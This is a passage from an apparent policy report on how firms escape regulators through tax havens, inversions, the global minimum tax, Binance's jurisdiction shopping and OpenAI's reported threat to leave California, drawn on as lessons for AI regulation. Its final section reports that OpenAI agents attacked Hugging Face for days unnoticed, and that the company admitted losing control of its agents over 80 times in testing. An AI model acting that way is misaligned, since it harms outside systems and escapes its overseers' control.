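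Blacklists add to that second pressure. The conference paper *A nut too hard to crack* (2014) describes how the OECD began new rounds of blacklisting after American investigations had already tarnished Switzerland's reputation. The blacklisting campaign overlapped with the American prosecutions, so it is hard to say how much it achieved in Switzerland by itself. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It cannot fine a country, but it asks members to examine transactions with those on its most serious list more closely and, in the worst cases, to restrict financial dealings with them. Foreign banks may then delay payments for a listed country's honest banks or close the accounts through which those banks obtain dollars, which gives the honest banks a reason to press their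 own government for reform. Some proposals to certify countries' oversight of AI rely on a similar threat of exclusion.

### How much came into view

The best measurement of the CRS's effect comes from Denmark, where researchers working with the tax administration estimated how much previously hidden wealth CRS reports had made visible. They concluded that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of the country's offshore tax gap, the tax that residents owed on wealth abroad but did not pay. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide has fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. The global figure is less reliable because it draws on the Danish result, and Denmark has a capable tax administration. Parrinello warns that other countries may not see the same improvement.

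Total offshore wealth did not fall, but this does not show that the CRS failed, because the CRS does not forbid keeping money abroad. Many owners seem to have left their assets where they were while tax authorities learned about them.

Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, whose 2023 study Parrinello summarises, found that the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73% where a haven enforced it strongly, but found no response where enforcement was weak. A haven can therefore satisfy foreign governments by signing up while its banks carry on much as before.

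Shell companies remain a weak point. In data from sixteen countries, only 3% of reported accounts belonged to companies or other legal entities, but those accounts held 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities that shared their figures could match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only about 60% of entities that merely hold investments.

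The standard also lets a bank pass the duty to report to smaller institutions, some of which the client controls. Bomare and Collin studied leaked records from an Isle of Man bank and found that it had passed on this duty for 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. In such cases the client may in effect be reporting on himself.

Some owners moved their money into property, which the CRS does not cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Other owners bought a second citizenship, which can lead a bank to send its report to the wrong country. After some countries began selling passports, deposits in tax havens from those countries rose by about 50%. Governments plan to begin exchanging information on property and crypto-assets in 2028, but far fewer have committed to doing so for property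 than for crypto-assets.

Poorer countries benefit least, because many cannot afford the systems needed to send data, and countries generally receive information under the CRS only if they can also supply it. Godar and Vergara estimate that 48% of the offshore wealth of residents of the Middle East and North Africa, and 37% of that of sub-Saharan Africans, is outside any form of automatic exchange. For Europe and Central Asia, potential coverage is close to 100%.

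The largest gap is the United States, which has never joined the CRS. It sends some information to its FATCA partners, but American banks do not have to identify the people behind accounts held by companies. This matters most in Latin America, whose residents keep about 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Automatic exchange formally covers 76% of the region's offshore wealth, but in practice it covers only 44% if accounts in the United States remain largely secret. Since 2006 the American share of the world's offshore wealth has grown while Switzerland's has shrunk. The campaign against secrecy may have caused some of that shift, though the growth of Asian financial centres and Chinese wealth probably contributed too.

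### Rules against inversions

The United States dealt with inversions differently. It could decline to recognise the move without needing leverage over Bermuda or Ireland, because the companies' headquarters and much of their business were still in America.

In 2004, Congress limited the tax benefits of moving a US company's legal home abroad. If the company's former shareholders own at least 80% of its new foreign parent, the United States continues to tax the group as American. If they own between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but the company loses some of the tax benefits of moving. The law exempts companies with substantial business in the new country. According to Marples and Gravelle, it effectively ended moves to havens where companies did no real business.

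Companies adapted by merging with smaller foreign companies just large enough to bring the ownership share below 80%, or by using the exception for real business in countries such as Britain. In 2012 the Treasury raised the share of its worldwide activity that a company needed in its new home from 10% to 25%. In 2014 it stopped companies from inflating the foreign partner's size with idle assets, and made it harder for them to use untaxed foreign profits after an inversion. The drug company AbbVie and the fruit company Chiquita cancelled their plans, while Burger King went ahead with its move to Canada.

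The largest case was the drug company Pfizer's planned $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish company. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the new group, which kept the deal outside the rules. But Allergan had grown partly by buying American companies. In April 2016 the Treasury decided to disregard growth from such purchases in the previous three years. By one campaign group's estimate, that raised the Pfizer shareholders' stake to about 70%. Pfizer withdrew two days later.

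Official figures on foreign purchases of US businesses suggest that the rules worked. Purchases by Irish companies fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016, a drop of 80%, while purchases from all countries fell by only 15%. In 2017 the Irish figure fell again, to $7 billion. These figures include ordinary takeovers as well as inversions, and a few very large mergers can distort them. But the first drop came well before Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in December 2017, a cut that CFO Brew (2025) calls the "real nail in the coffin" of inversions. Expectations of that reform may explain part of the second drop, since Pfizer's chief executive said in 2017 that large deals were waiting for it. The rules probably stopped the wave of inversions, and the lower rate then removed much of the reason for another. In 2022 three tax lawyers published an article titled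 *No One Is Doing Inversions Anymore* (DeNovio, McCrain and Pandolph, 2022).

Congress also directly raised the cost of leaving. Shareholders generally owe tax on their gains when a company inverts, and its executives face a special tax on their share-based pay, which the 2017 reform raised from 15% to 20%. The reform also taxed companies' accumulated foreign profits at 8% or 15.5%, but a company that inverts within ten years of the reform must pay 35% instead. In the model of exit costs, these are penalties that a firm still faces after it leaves.

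A company can still leave through a merger in which its shareholders give up more of the ownership. In 2017 Praxair, an American industrial gas company, announced a merger with Linde of Germany in which each side would own half. The rules do not treat such a deal as an inversion, but the shareholders give up majority control, which they would keep if the company only moved its address to Bermuda.

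An AI law can disregard a paper move in the same way, and the FRONTIER Act would do so. But tax lawyers spent more than a decade finding gaps in the inversion rules, and the Treasury could close many of them only because Congress had authorized it to write regulations.

### The global minimum tax

Profit shifting is harder to stop because the company does not have to change its nationality. In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a response known as Pillar Two, built around a 15% minimum tax on multinational groups with revenue above €750 million. The tax applies separately in each country where a group earns profits.

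Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 3%, roughly €12 million short of the 15% global minimum. The haven can collect the shortfall itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". The group pays about the same in each case, so moving the profit saves it less, and a haven that keeps its rate low without a top-up tax leaves the revenue for other countries to collect.

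Speck (2026) writes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from the global minimum tax, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. These are forecasts, and he asks whether such havens will now compete through tax incentives and lighter regulation instead.

The agreement depended on the United States, home to many of the largest multinationals. In January 2025 President Trump withdrew from it, objecting that it allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". His administration also threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-up taxes, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* recounts. The G7 reached a political agreement with Washington that June. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced the detailed version, a "side-by-side" arrangement accepted by 147 countries and territories,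 and Trump has since dropped the threat of retaliation.

Under this arrangement, groups with an American parent are exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later (EY, 2026). The stated reason is that the United States has its own minimum tax rules. American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries that levy them. Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power* (2026) notes that their obligations for 2024 and 2025 also remain. Other countries can qualify for the exemption if their tax rules are strict enough, but only the United States had qualified when the package came out, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*.

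If an American company books profits in a haven without a top-up tax, other governments can therefore no longer collect the difference. The minimum tax still applies in full to a German or Japanese competitor. In 2009 the United States could make Switzerland change course because Swiss banks needed dollars. No other government had comparable leverage over the United States, and other governments exempted American companies when it threatened retaliation. Foreign regulators of American AI developers may meet the same resistance, and their leverage will depend mainly on how much the developers want access to their markets.

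## Crypto exchanges: Binance and the search for a lenient regulator

UBS had its head office in Switzerland, where a regulator could order it to hand over its files. Some cryptocurrency exchanges have tried to avoid having such a regulator. An exchange matches buyers and sellers of digital coins such as bitcoin, usually holds the coins for them, and charges a fee on each trade. It runs on software, so it can change countries more easily than a bank can. Binance, the largest exchange, spent years moving between countries, apparently in search of lighter rules or enforcement, a practice called jurisdiction shopping. The United States eventually penalised it, but by then Binance handled more than half of the world's trading on company-run exchanges.

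### A company without a headquarters

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian entrepreneur, launched Binance in July 2017, in Shanghai according to DL News' *Did Binance just make Abu Dhabi its global HQ?* or in Hong Kong according to Weiss (2025), *Binance has been proudly nomadic for years*. Within weeks China banned cryptocurrency trading, and Zhao moved the business to Japan. Binance then announced a move to Malta, and later registered companies in the Cayman Islands and the Seychelles. In 2021 it tried to set up in Singapore but withdrew its licence application, and then turned to Dubai.

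For years Binance proudly refused to name a headquarters. Weiss recalls Zhao saying in 2020 that the company's office was wherever he happened to sit. In 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US derivatives markets, charged Zhao and several Binance companies. It called the missing headquarters "a deliberate approach to attempt to avoid regulation". According to the CFTC, Zhao had told an internal meeting that Binance used companies in different jurisdictions to "keep countries clean".

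### What tied Binance to the United States

Many of Binance's best customers were American, wherever the company was located. The most detailed account is the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the law against money laundering. Binance admitted the facts in its separate criminal plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest, so parts of the order give only the government's side. But much of the order quotes the company's own messages.

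American law covers a foreign business that transfers money if it operates "wholly or in substantial part within the United States". Such a business must have an anti-money-laundering programme within 90 days of starting up, register with FinCEN within 180 days, and report suspicious transactions. Binance wrote its first programme after a year, and never registered or reported a suspicious transaction.

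The main platform had more than a million American users. Binance also employed more than 100 people in the United States, including its chief technology officer, and had bought an American company that supplied digital wallets. It offered a coin tied to the dollar with an American financial institution, and more than $23 billion of the coin was in circulation in November 2022.

Large trading firms mattered most to Binance. It gave its heaviest users VIP status, and American VIPs at times brought in roughly 15% to 20% of its transaction fees. In October 2020 a single American VIP accounted for 12% of all trading on the platform. Some of these firms constantly offer to buy and sell, which lets other customers trade quickly at a good price. Losing them would have made Binance less attractive to customers in other countries too, so they were probably worth more than their fees.

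In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans from the main platform and opened a smaller exchange for them, Binance.US. FinCEN found that the controls on the main platform were weak, that managers knew this, and that staff helped valuable American customers stay. Zhao described the goal as limiting the company's losses while making "the US regulatory authorities not trouble us". A 2018 presentation to senior managers had proposed an American company that would attract regulators' attention and "accept nominal fines in exchange for enforcement forbearance". Management sent the presentation's author a message rejecting the idea, but FinCEN concluded that Binance.US served much the same purpose.

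Lancieri and colleagues would call this evasion, because Binance kept its legal home abroad while still supplying the American market. It avoided the cost of complying without giving up its American customers. But keeping those customers, along with staff and partners, also gave American prosecutors leverage over it. They would have found it much harder to punish an exchange that had actually left the American market, though they would also have had less reason to.

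### The 2023 settlement

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, registration and sanctions. The US Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts the total penalty at $4.3 billion, including a $2.5 billion forfeiture and a $1.8 billion fine. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and resigned as chief executive.

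Binance also had to accept two monitors, outside firms that check a company's compliance at the company's expense and report to the government. The Justice Department's monitor serves for three years and FinCEN's for five. FinCEN suspended $150 million of its penalty, but Binance must pay that amount if it breaks its commitments.

American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* describes the deal as "designed to keep the company operating", so the United States did not impose incapacitation, the sanction at the peak of the pyramid. In the American market, however, the settlement came close to it. Binance agreed to complete the withdrawal it had announced in 2019 by removing the remaining American users from its main platform, and to check every year that none had returned.

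Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said that any institution wanting the benefits of the US financial system had to follow its rules, "wherever located". The threat of losing access to the dollar, which had worked on UBS, probably worked on Binance too. The case is good evidence that a company can't escape American enforcement just by having no headquarters, at least while it depends on American customers and finance.

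### What six years of delay were worth

More than six years passed between Binance's launch and the guilty pleas. By 2021 it handled about half of all spot trading (the immediate purchase and sale of coins) on company-run exchanges. In 2022 its share rose to about 60% while the market shrank.

FinCEN attributes part of this growth to the offences. For four years Binance let people open accounts with only an email address, which brought in customers quickly. Traders prefer an exchange that already has many traders, so early growth led to more growth. Competitors that spent money on compliance were at a disadvantage. FinCEN doesn't estimate how large Binance would have become if it had obeyed the law, and it may well have attracted customers for other reasons. But the US Department of Justice reports that Zhao knew identity checks would drive some customers away and told employees it was "better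 to ask for forgiveness than permission".

The Justice Department puts Binance's profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022 at more than $1.6 billion. The $4.3 billion penalty was about 2.7 times as much. If those were the only gains and losses, a company that put its chance of paying the penalty below about 37% would have expected to profit from breaking the law. Delay raises the expected profit, because the gains arrive before the penalty. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment of $4.3 billion due in six years is worth only about $2.4 billion today. The calculation also leaves out the gains that Binance made and kept in the rest of the world by becoming the market leader.

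Some of the statute's penalties did little to discourage delay. FinCEN could charge $9,966 for each day that Binance failed to register and $67,544 for each day that it lacked an effective programme against money laundering. Together these came to about $28 million a year, less than a tenth of Binance's average annual profit from American users. The total could reach billions only because FinCEN could also charge for every suspicious transaction that Binance failed to report, and FinCEN had identified hundreds of thousands. The FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement. That is almost the same as FinCEN's daily charge for failing to register, and by itself it would give a large AI developer little reason to comply quickly.

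It is hard to say how much of the delay came from Binance's mobility. Misleading answers caused some of it. In May 2018 Binance told an American authority that it had no business operations in that authority's jurisdiction, and in August 2019 it gave a state regulator false or misleading information about its controls. During FinCEN's investigation it produced documents late and refused to fully answer even basic questions about its American customers. A company based in New York could have done the same, though officials could have inspected its offices and questioned its managers more easily. The agencies were also dealing with a new industry and might have been slow anyway.

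### After the settlement

Zhao served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, according to the newsletter Unchained. Living abroad had not protected him from prosecution. The pardon did not return the company's $4.3 billion, but it may weaken the deterrent for other executives, who can now hope to be pardoned too.

Binance also tried to get rid of its monitors. In April 2025, reports emerged that it had asked the Treasury to remove the monitor overseeing its anti-money-laundering controls. That September, Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) described talks about ending the Justice Department's monitorship, which had begun only in May 2024. PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement* reports that the department had already released three other companies from monitoring, and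 that the head of its criminal division thought monitors could "interfere with lawful business operations".

Binance came close to having a home base in December 2025, when Abu Dhabi's financial regulator licensed three of its companies, an exchange, a clearing house and a broker-dealer, to run the global platform. Binance (2025) announced that the licensed business would start on 5 January 2026 and that it had more than 300 million registered users. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, had previously run the Abu Dhabi regulator. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, had invested $2 billion in the company in March 2025, and Semafor's *Crypto giant Binance to transfer operations to Abu Dhabi* (2025) reports that 1,000 employees, a fifth of the workforce, were in the United Arab Emirates. Binance still would not call Abu Dhabi its headquarters, and a spokesperson told DL News that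 the idea of a headquarters "feels a bit old-fashioned".

It is not yet clear whether Abu Dhabi is a lenient regulator. Binance calls the emirate's rules a "gold standard", but a newly licensed company has reason to praise its regulator. The emirate has a financial interest in the exchange's success, which could make it reluctant to impose severe sanctions. But Binance now has staff, licences and a major investor there, so it has more to lose than it did when it moved from country to country. Binance evidently wanted a recognised regulator in the end, since its announcement presents the licence as a source of credibility and of access to other markets. Even a very mobile firm can therefore lose business if it has no home regulator.

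The licences did not end American supervision. In February 2026 Fortune, citing internal compliance records, reported that more than $1 billion had moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025, after the guilty plea. Binance disputed the reports, and Teng said the company had found no sanctions violations. In May the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). Two Democratic members of Congress, Casten and Meeks, wrote to both monitors for updates. The 2025 talks had evidently not freed the company, because *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) describes it as still under a court-ordered monitor that September.

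By then federal prosecutors were investigating whether Binance had violated sanctions on Iran by failing to stop certain trades. Binance told McKay (2026), in *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions*, that it had "a zero-tolerance policy for sanctions violations". In October the head of the Justice Department's criminal division confirmed that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Prosecutors had not charged the company or its employees, and the review may end without charges. If they establish a breach, they could revive the original charges and seek billions of dollars more, according to 채's *美 법무부, 바이낸스 43억 달러 합의 이행 조사* (2026). The settlement therefore left the United States with a severe penalty it could pursue without building a new case from scratch.

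Binance has also come to need the American government's help. Around 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from it. Within four weeks, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance said in November that it had replaced everything stolen. Three years after receiving one of the largest corporate penalties in American history, Binance still has American supervisors and still describes itself as the world's largest exchange by users and trading volume.

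### BitMEX and the limits of making an example

American agencies could hardly ignore an exchange as large as Binance, but they also pursued a smaller one, BitMEX. It launched in 2014 under a parent company registered in the Seychelles and specialised in derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of a coin. In October 2020 the CFTC charged it with running an unregistered trading platform and breaking rules, including those on money laundering. In August 2021 BitMEX agreed to pay up to $100 million to settle with both the CFTC and FinCEN.

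Similarly, registration in the Seychelles did not protect BitMEX from charges, but the first ones came about six years after its launch. American agencies were apparently slow to act against offshore exchanges, whether or not the exchanges kept changing countries.

FinCEN found little sign that prompt action against other exchanges had frightened Binance into complying, which might have made up for some of this slowness. Two weeks after Binance's launch in 2017, FinCEN penalised BTC-e, an exchange in Russia that also let customers trade without identifying themselves. An outside adviser soon explained the similarities to Binance's chief compliance officer, but Binance kept opening such accounts until August 2021. In October 2020 the same officer wrote that the BitMEX case had made management "more cautious" about American connections. He was replying to a request to exempt a large American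 trading firm from some identity checks, which he approved the same day.

Offshore companies also continued to offer derivatives, BitMEX's speciality, after BitMEX was penalised, which is a form of leakage. By 2022 Binance had about 60% of derivatives trading, roughly the same as its share of spot trading.

Binance and BitMEX show that the United States can reach offshore exchanges that serve Americans, but two cases can't show how often it succeeds. Both cases also come from enforcement records, which are biased toward successes because exchanges that American agencies never caught, or never managed to punish, don't appear in settlements.

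### Did token sales move to Europe?

A study of token sales, the start-up fundraising mentioned earlier, avoids part of this problem because it counts activity in every region instead of starting from the firms that regulators punished. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded in a report that the tokens of one project, The DAO, were securities. The report made no new law, but its reasoning could apply to many other token sales, and enforcement actions followed.

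Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, asked whether sales then shifted to Europe, where several countries had friendlier or clearer rules. They collected 2,276 sales from 2014 to 2021, assigned each to one of eight world regions, and counted each region's monthly sales. They compared the change in Europe after July 2017 with the average change elsewhere. This method removes fixed differences between regions and any boom or slump that changes sales by the same number everywhere.

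The authors estimate that after the SEC's report, Europe gained 13.9 sales a month relative to other regions (standard error 6.6). It had averaged only 2.6 a month before the report. The monthly averages calculated from their totals show where the estimate comes from.

| | January 2014 to June 2017 | July 2017 to December 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 a month | 18.7 a month | 7.2-fold |
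| Average of the other seven regions | 0.5 a month | 2.7 a month | 5.4-fold |

Europe gained 16.1 token sales a month and the average region elsewhere gained 2.2, a difference of 13.9. But Europe started from a much higher level, and the whole market was booming. If European sales had grown 5.4-fold, as sales elsewhere did, they would have reached about 14.1 a month. They exceeded that by only about 4.5 a month, a third of the 13.9. The paper's alternative model, which compares growth rates, gives a similar result, with European sales about 32% higher than they would otherwise have been. Europe's share of the world's token sales rose from 43% to 50%, which is a real shift but a much smaller one than 13.9 extra sales a month suggests.

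Another result fits jurisdiction shopping. When the authors left out Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, all popular with crypto companies, their estimate fell from 13.9 to 5.7. However, they classified sales mainly by where the seller had registered a company, which they acknowledge may differ from where people worked. Some of the movement may therefore have been on paper, as with corporate inversions.

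The link to the SEC is weaker. If American enforcement had driven sellers away, North America should have lost ground to other regions. The same calculation for North America shows a small relative gain of 1.3 sales a month. That test favours regions that started with more sales, so it doesn't rule out some departures, but it shows no exodus. Other things changed at about the same time. China banned cryptocurrency trading within weeks of the SEC's report, and several European governments were courting the industry. The paper warns against strong causal claims because it has only eight regions to compare.

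They also cite earlier research by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, who found that after restrictions in one country, token sales tend to rise elsewhere in the short term. Given these studies, some movement is likely. But a start-up selling tokens could often move by registering a company in another country, and even so, Europe's market share rose by only seven percentage points.

### How an exchange differs from an AI developer

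AI developers share some of the traits that made Binance hard to regulate. They provide a service over the internet and can employ people in many countries. A developer that ignored a safety rule while its rivals complied could also release models sooner and win customers who might stay, much as Binance gained from skipping identity checks.

A long delay would probably do more harm in AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so mass-market chatbots have existed for less than six years. Regulators could also repair some of the damage Binance did. FinCEN made it pay for a review of its transactions from 2018 to 2022 and belatedly report the suspicious ones, which might still help investigators. But if a developer's model helped someone cause a catastrophe, no later review or fine could undo it. A regulator of frontier AI therefore needs sanctions that work within months, and the power to halt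 a deployment matters more to it than it did to FinCEN.

The largest American AI developers also have American head offices to give up, which Binance never had. Binance arranged its companies across several jurisdictions while it was still small, and the United States spent years establishing who was responsible for what. OpenAI and Anthropic grew in San Francisco, and American courts can easily reach their managers, main offices and many of their investors. The two companies would have to leave openly, which would give officials time to respond.

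The biggest difference between crypto exchanges and AI developers is probably physical infrastructure. An exchange can run on ordinary rented servers, and Zhao could move his within weeks of China's ban. A frontier AI developer needs vast data centres full of scarce chips, which it can't take with it when it changes its registered address.

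## Moving the headquarters or place of incorporation: OpenAI and California

Moving a developer's registered address or head office is simplest between US states, because employees don't need visas and customers may not notice. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California. The company stayed, but it used its presence in the state to bargain, and California asked for advance notice of any future move.

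### What incorporation decides

An American company can incorporate in a state where it does almost no business. That state's company law then governs what lawyers call its internal affairs, such as how shareholders elect directors and when they can sue them. Safety, consumer and criminal laws generally apply to what a company does in a state, wherever it is incorporated. For example, Ohio can enforce its safety laws against a Delaware company that sells a dangerous toy in Ohio.

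OpenAI consists of a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit company that the foundation controls. Both are Delaware corporations with their main offices in San Francisco, according to a complaint by the Florida Attorney General. Because OpenAI has never been incorporated in California, moving its incorporation from Delaware to another state, such as Nevada, would change little for California's regulators.

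Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer law in June 2026, although the company is neither incorporated nor headquartered there. Other states became involved after experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers. If OpenAI left California for Texas, it would still face all of these officials.

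Where a company is incorporated can affect safety indirectly. The Delaware charter of OpenAI's for-profit company requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. If the company reincorporated in another state, it would need an equivalent clause in its new charter, and that state's law would determine what the clause meant.

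### What triggers the state AI laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not mention where the developer is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or where it trained the model. Read literally, the law would cover a Texas company that trained its model in Texas and had no customers in California. But a court would probably require some connection to California, because the US Constitution limits a state's power over people and conduct elsewhere.

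The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes such a limit. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, but covers a model only if at least some of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this narrower scope may help the law survive legal challenges. The law has large developers give their headquarters address, but only for a register.

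OpenAI could therefore move its head office from San Francisco to Austin and still be subject to both California's and New York's laws, as long as it served customers in those two states. To escape New York's law, it would have to keep its models out of New York altogether and give up its customers there.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 probably do depend on where people work. The law forbids developers from retaliating against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. This ban is in California's Labor Code, and state labour law mainly protects people who work in the state. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. A developer that moved its safety team from San Francisco to New York might therefore remove the team's protection under SB 53, even though the company would still be subject to the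 law.

### The restructuring and the reported threat

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to attract investors. By 2025 it wanted to convert that arm into a more conventional company in which investors could hold shares. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the conversion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan, and either could sue or set conditions.

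California's power came from charity law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions wanted him to use this power. One member, the San Francisco Foundation, argued in *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that he could make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars in assets to other nonprofits.

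In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes the company's reply that it had "no plans to leave". The reply doesn't contradict the report, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

Leaving California would have been a poor legal defence, because the state's charity law would still have covered OpenAI while it did business or held assets there, and Delaware's review would have continued. Moving would also have been expensive. Hoodline lists two San Francisco office deals covering about 800,000 square feet in total, and many of OpenAI's researchers could have joined a nearby rival instead of moving. If the threat to leave had any force, it was probably because California stood to lose jobs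 and tax revenue.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then dropped the threat. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report, Altman told Bonta in October that OpenAI would not leave California or sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to sue, but the two sides reached an agreement.

### What the memorandum says

The agreement is a six-page memorandum dated 27 October 2025 between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. In return, OpenAI made commitments about its structure, safety oversight and location.

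Under paragraph 1, OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, "subject to" the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that staying would harm the mission, they could argue that the paragraph allowed them to leave. The paragraph also sets no minimum number of employees or offices, so OpenAI could keep a head office in San Francisco and open every new laboratory in another state.

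Paragraph 19(d) requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20, the notice does not count as filed until it includes all material facts. If OpenAI sent a notice on 1 June without explaining why the move was necessary, and supplied the explanation on 15 June, the nonprofit could not consent until 6 July. In the meantime, the attorney general could demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

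The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto. Paragraph 20 refers to the cost of "making the determination", which suggests that the office will reach some decision, but no paragraph requires OpenAI to obey it. The notice mainly gives the attorney general time to negotiate or go to court. He could argue that the boards had no good reason under paragraph 1 to leave, or that the move would harm charitable assets. Both sides have accepted the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes about the memorandum.

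The notice requirement may have a gap. It applies before the nonprofit consents to a move, but paragraph 7, which lists the company decisions that need the nonprofit's approval, does not mention relocating the headquarters. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the company could therefore move without the nonprofit's consent, and so without notice. The argument looks weak because paragraph 19(d) expressly covers the company's headquarters and the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. The list of events that require notice also omits reincorporation, unless it involves a change in control, the mission or the nonprofit's special voting rights.

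The other commitments would survive a move. For example, the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. The memorandum is a contract that California could try to enforce even if OpenAI left, so it may constrain the company more than the promise about the headquarters does.

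### Did the threat work?

Altman's promise to stay probably helped OpenAI a little. Asianet Newsable describes it as one of the assurances that helped win approval, and says San Francisco's mayor called Bonta to stress that the company was still in the city. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to California. Officials would have had little reason to include this, or to ask for notice of a move, if they didn't care about losing OpenAI.

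But OpenAI's threat did not prevent it from having to make its largest concession. In May 2025, four months before the Journal's report, the company had agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware also let the restructuring proceed, although OpenAI had no comparable workforce there. This suggests the concessions would have satisfied Bonta without any threat. However, Delaware has its own reason to please companies, since it earns fees from incorporating them.

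The promise to stay was also a small concession for OpenAI, because its staff and offices already tied it to San Francisco and paragraph 1 lets the boards reconsider. In the model of exit costs, OpenAI was a firm that would probably have stayed anyway. It may have received some credit for doing so, but it did not receive lasting protection, as the same attorney general sued it about a year later.

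### California's suit after the Hugging Face attack

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. American agencies took more than six years to bring Binance to a guilty plea. The cases are very different, and Bonta's has only begun, but he did not have to work out who ran OpenAI or where they were.

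The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told Barmann (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

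The suit's two claims rest on older laws, one against unfair business practices and the other against public nuisances. This may be because SB 53 is a poor fit for the attack. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and a hack that caused none of these might not qualify. The older laws are broader, and neither requires a company to be headquartered in California.

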